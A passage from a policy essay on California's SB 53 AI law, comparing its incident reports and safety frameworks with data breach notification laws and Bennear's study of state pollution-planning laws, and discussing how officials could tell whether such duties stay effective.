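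The published version, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used more years of data and reached a different result. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. Breaches at companies caused at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts, so by this estimate the laws reduced the total by at most about 2 per cent (0.061 × 0.35 ≈ 0.021).

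The true benefit could be larger. Someone who receives a notice may discover and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes the law look less effective. A national company that improves its security for customers in one state probably improves it for everyone, so states without a law benefit too and the difference between states shrinks. Kesari also objects that researchers usually treat these laws as if they all did the same thing, which could hide a strong effect from the better-designed ones.

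People also value breach notices for reasons other than preventing theft. They may want to know who has their data even if nobody misuses it. But 2 per cent is a modest effect for a law whose main purpose is to prevent harm and which has been in force for more than 20 years.

California's AI incident rule will be harder to improve in the same way. Data breaches are common and most do limited damage, so legislators could learn from thousands of them and still take 14 years to fix a mistake. Serious AI incidents are rarer, and one could cause a catastrophe before legislators amend the law. Legislators could learn some of what they need from near misses, but only if companies have to report them.

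Breach notices and SB 53's incident reports also go to different people. Someone who gets a breach notice can change a password or freeze a credit file the same day. The incident reports go to a state office in confidence, and they will prevent harm only if officials act on them. But a few developers produce far fewer reports than thousands of businesses do, so officials could read each one carefully and call the company about it.

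### Laws that made factories plan

SB 53's safety frameworks are closer to a different kind of rule, which scholars call management-based regulation. It requires a company to plan but lets it choose both its goals and its methods. Some critics of SB 53 think such a duty requires almost nothing of companies.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States. During the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk, but did not require any specific reduction.

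Simply comparing emissions before and after the laws would have been misleading. Plants had been reporting their emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1988. Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke report that releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45 per cent between 1988 and 1995, so plants in the 14 states would probably have released less even without the laws. EPA, the federal environmental agency, which funded the research, explains that the research used differences between states' requirements to separate the effect of the laws from other causes.

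Suppose a plant in a state with a planning law cuts its releases from 100,000 pounds to 50,000, while a similar plant in a state without one cuts them from 100,000 to 60,000. Only the first plant's extra 10,000-pound reduction counts as evidence for the law. These numbers are invented, and the actual study had to deal with plants that differed in many other ways.

Bennear found that plants under the planning laws had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states adopted their programmes, also found strong evidence that such rules can affect pollution.

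These results suggest that a duty to plan can change what companies do. Plants did more than file documents, even though the laws set no target. One possible reason is that managers had never looked closely at where their waste came from, and when they did, they found that some of it was cheap to avoid.

Plants reported their own emissions, so some of the reported decline could be false. To check for one form of this, Bennear examined whether plants under the laws had started reporting fewer chemicals.

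### Staying applicable and staying effective

A planning law may also work well at first and then stop, even though it still applies and its wording is still clear. A plant's first review might find a leaking valve and a solvent with a safer substitute. By the fifth review, the remaining fixes may cost more than they save, and staff may just copy the previous plan.

A rule is applicable as long as people can tell whom it binds and what it requires, and effective as long as obeying it reduces the harm. Process rules usually stay applicable longer than technical ones, but we can infer little from this about how long they stay effective. A technical rule can also stay applicable after it has lost most of its effect. In 2005 an exporter could still calculate a computer's MTOPS to see whether it needed a licence, years after clusters had made the answer largely irrelevant.

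Nobody will be able to test SB 53's frameworks the way Bennear tested pollution plans. The Act covers only a few developers, while the study covered more than 31,000 plants. Those developers sell their models in every state, so there is no group of similar companies outside the law to compare them with. AI risk also has no agreed measure comparable to pounds of toxic waste. A year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the frameworks work, because most years would probably pass without one anyway.

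Officials could still look for signs that a framework has stopped affecting what a company does. SB 53 requires a yearly review, and the law could make the company list every test, safeguard or release decision it changed as a result. This is like asking whether a factory changed its production, which Bennear could measure separately from its emissions. A company could pad the list with trivial changes, so an auditor would need to check a few of them against internal records. If several reviews in a row led to no real changes while the company's models became much more capable, officials would have good reason to think the duty still applied but no longer worked.
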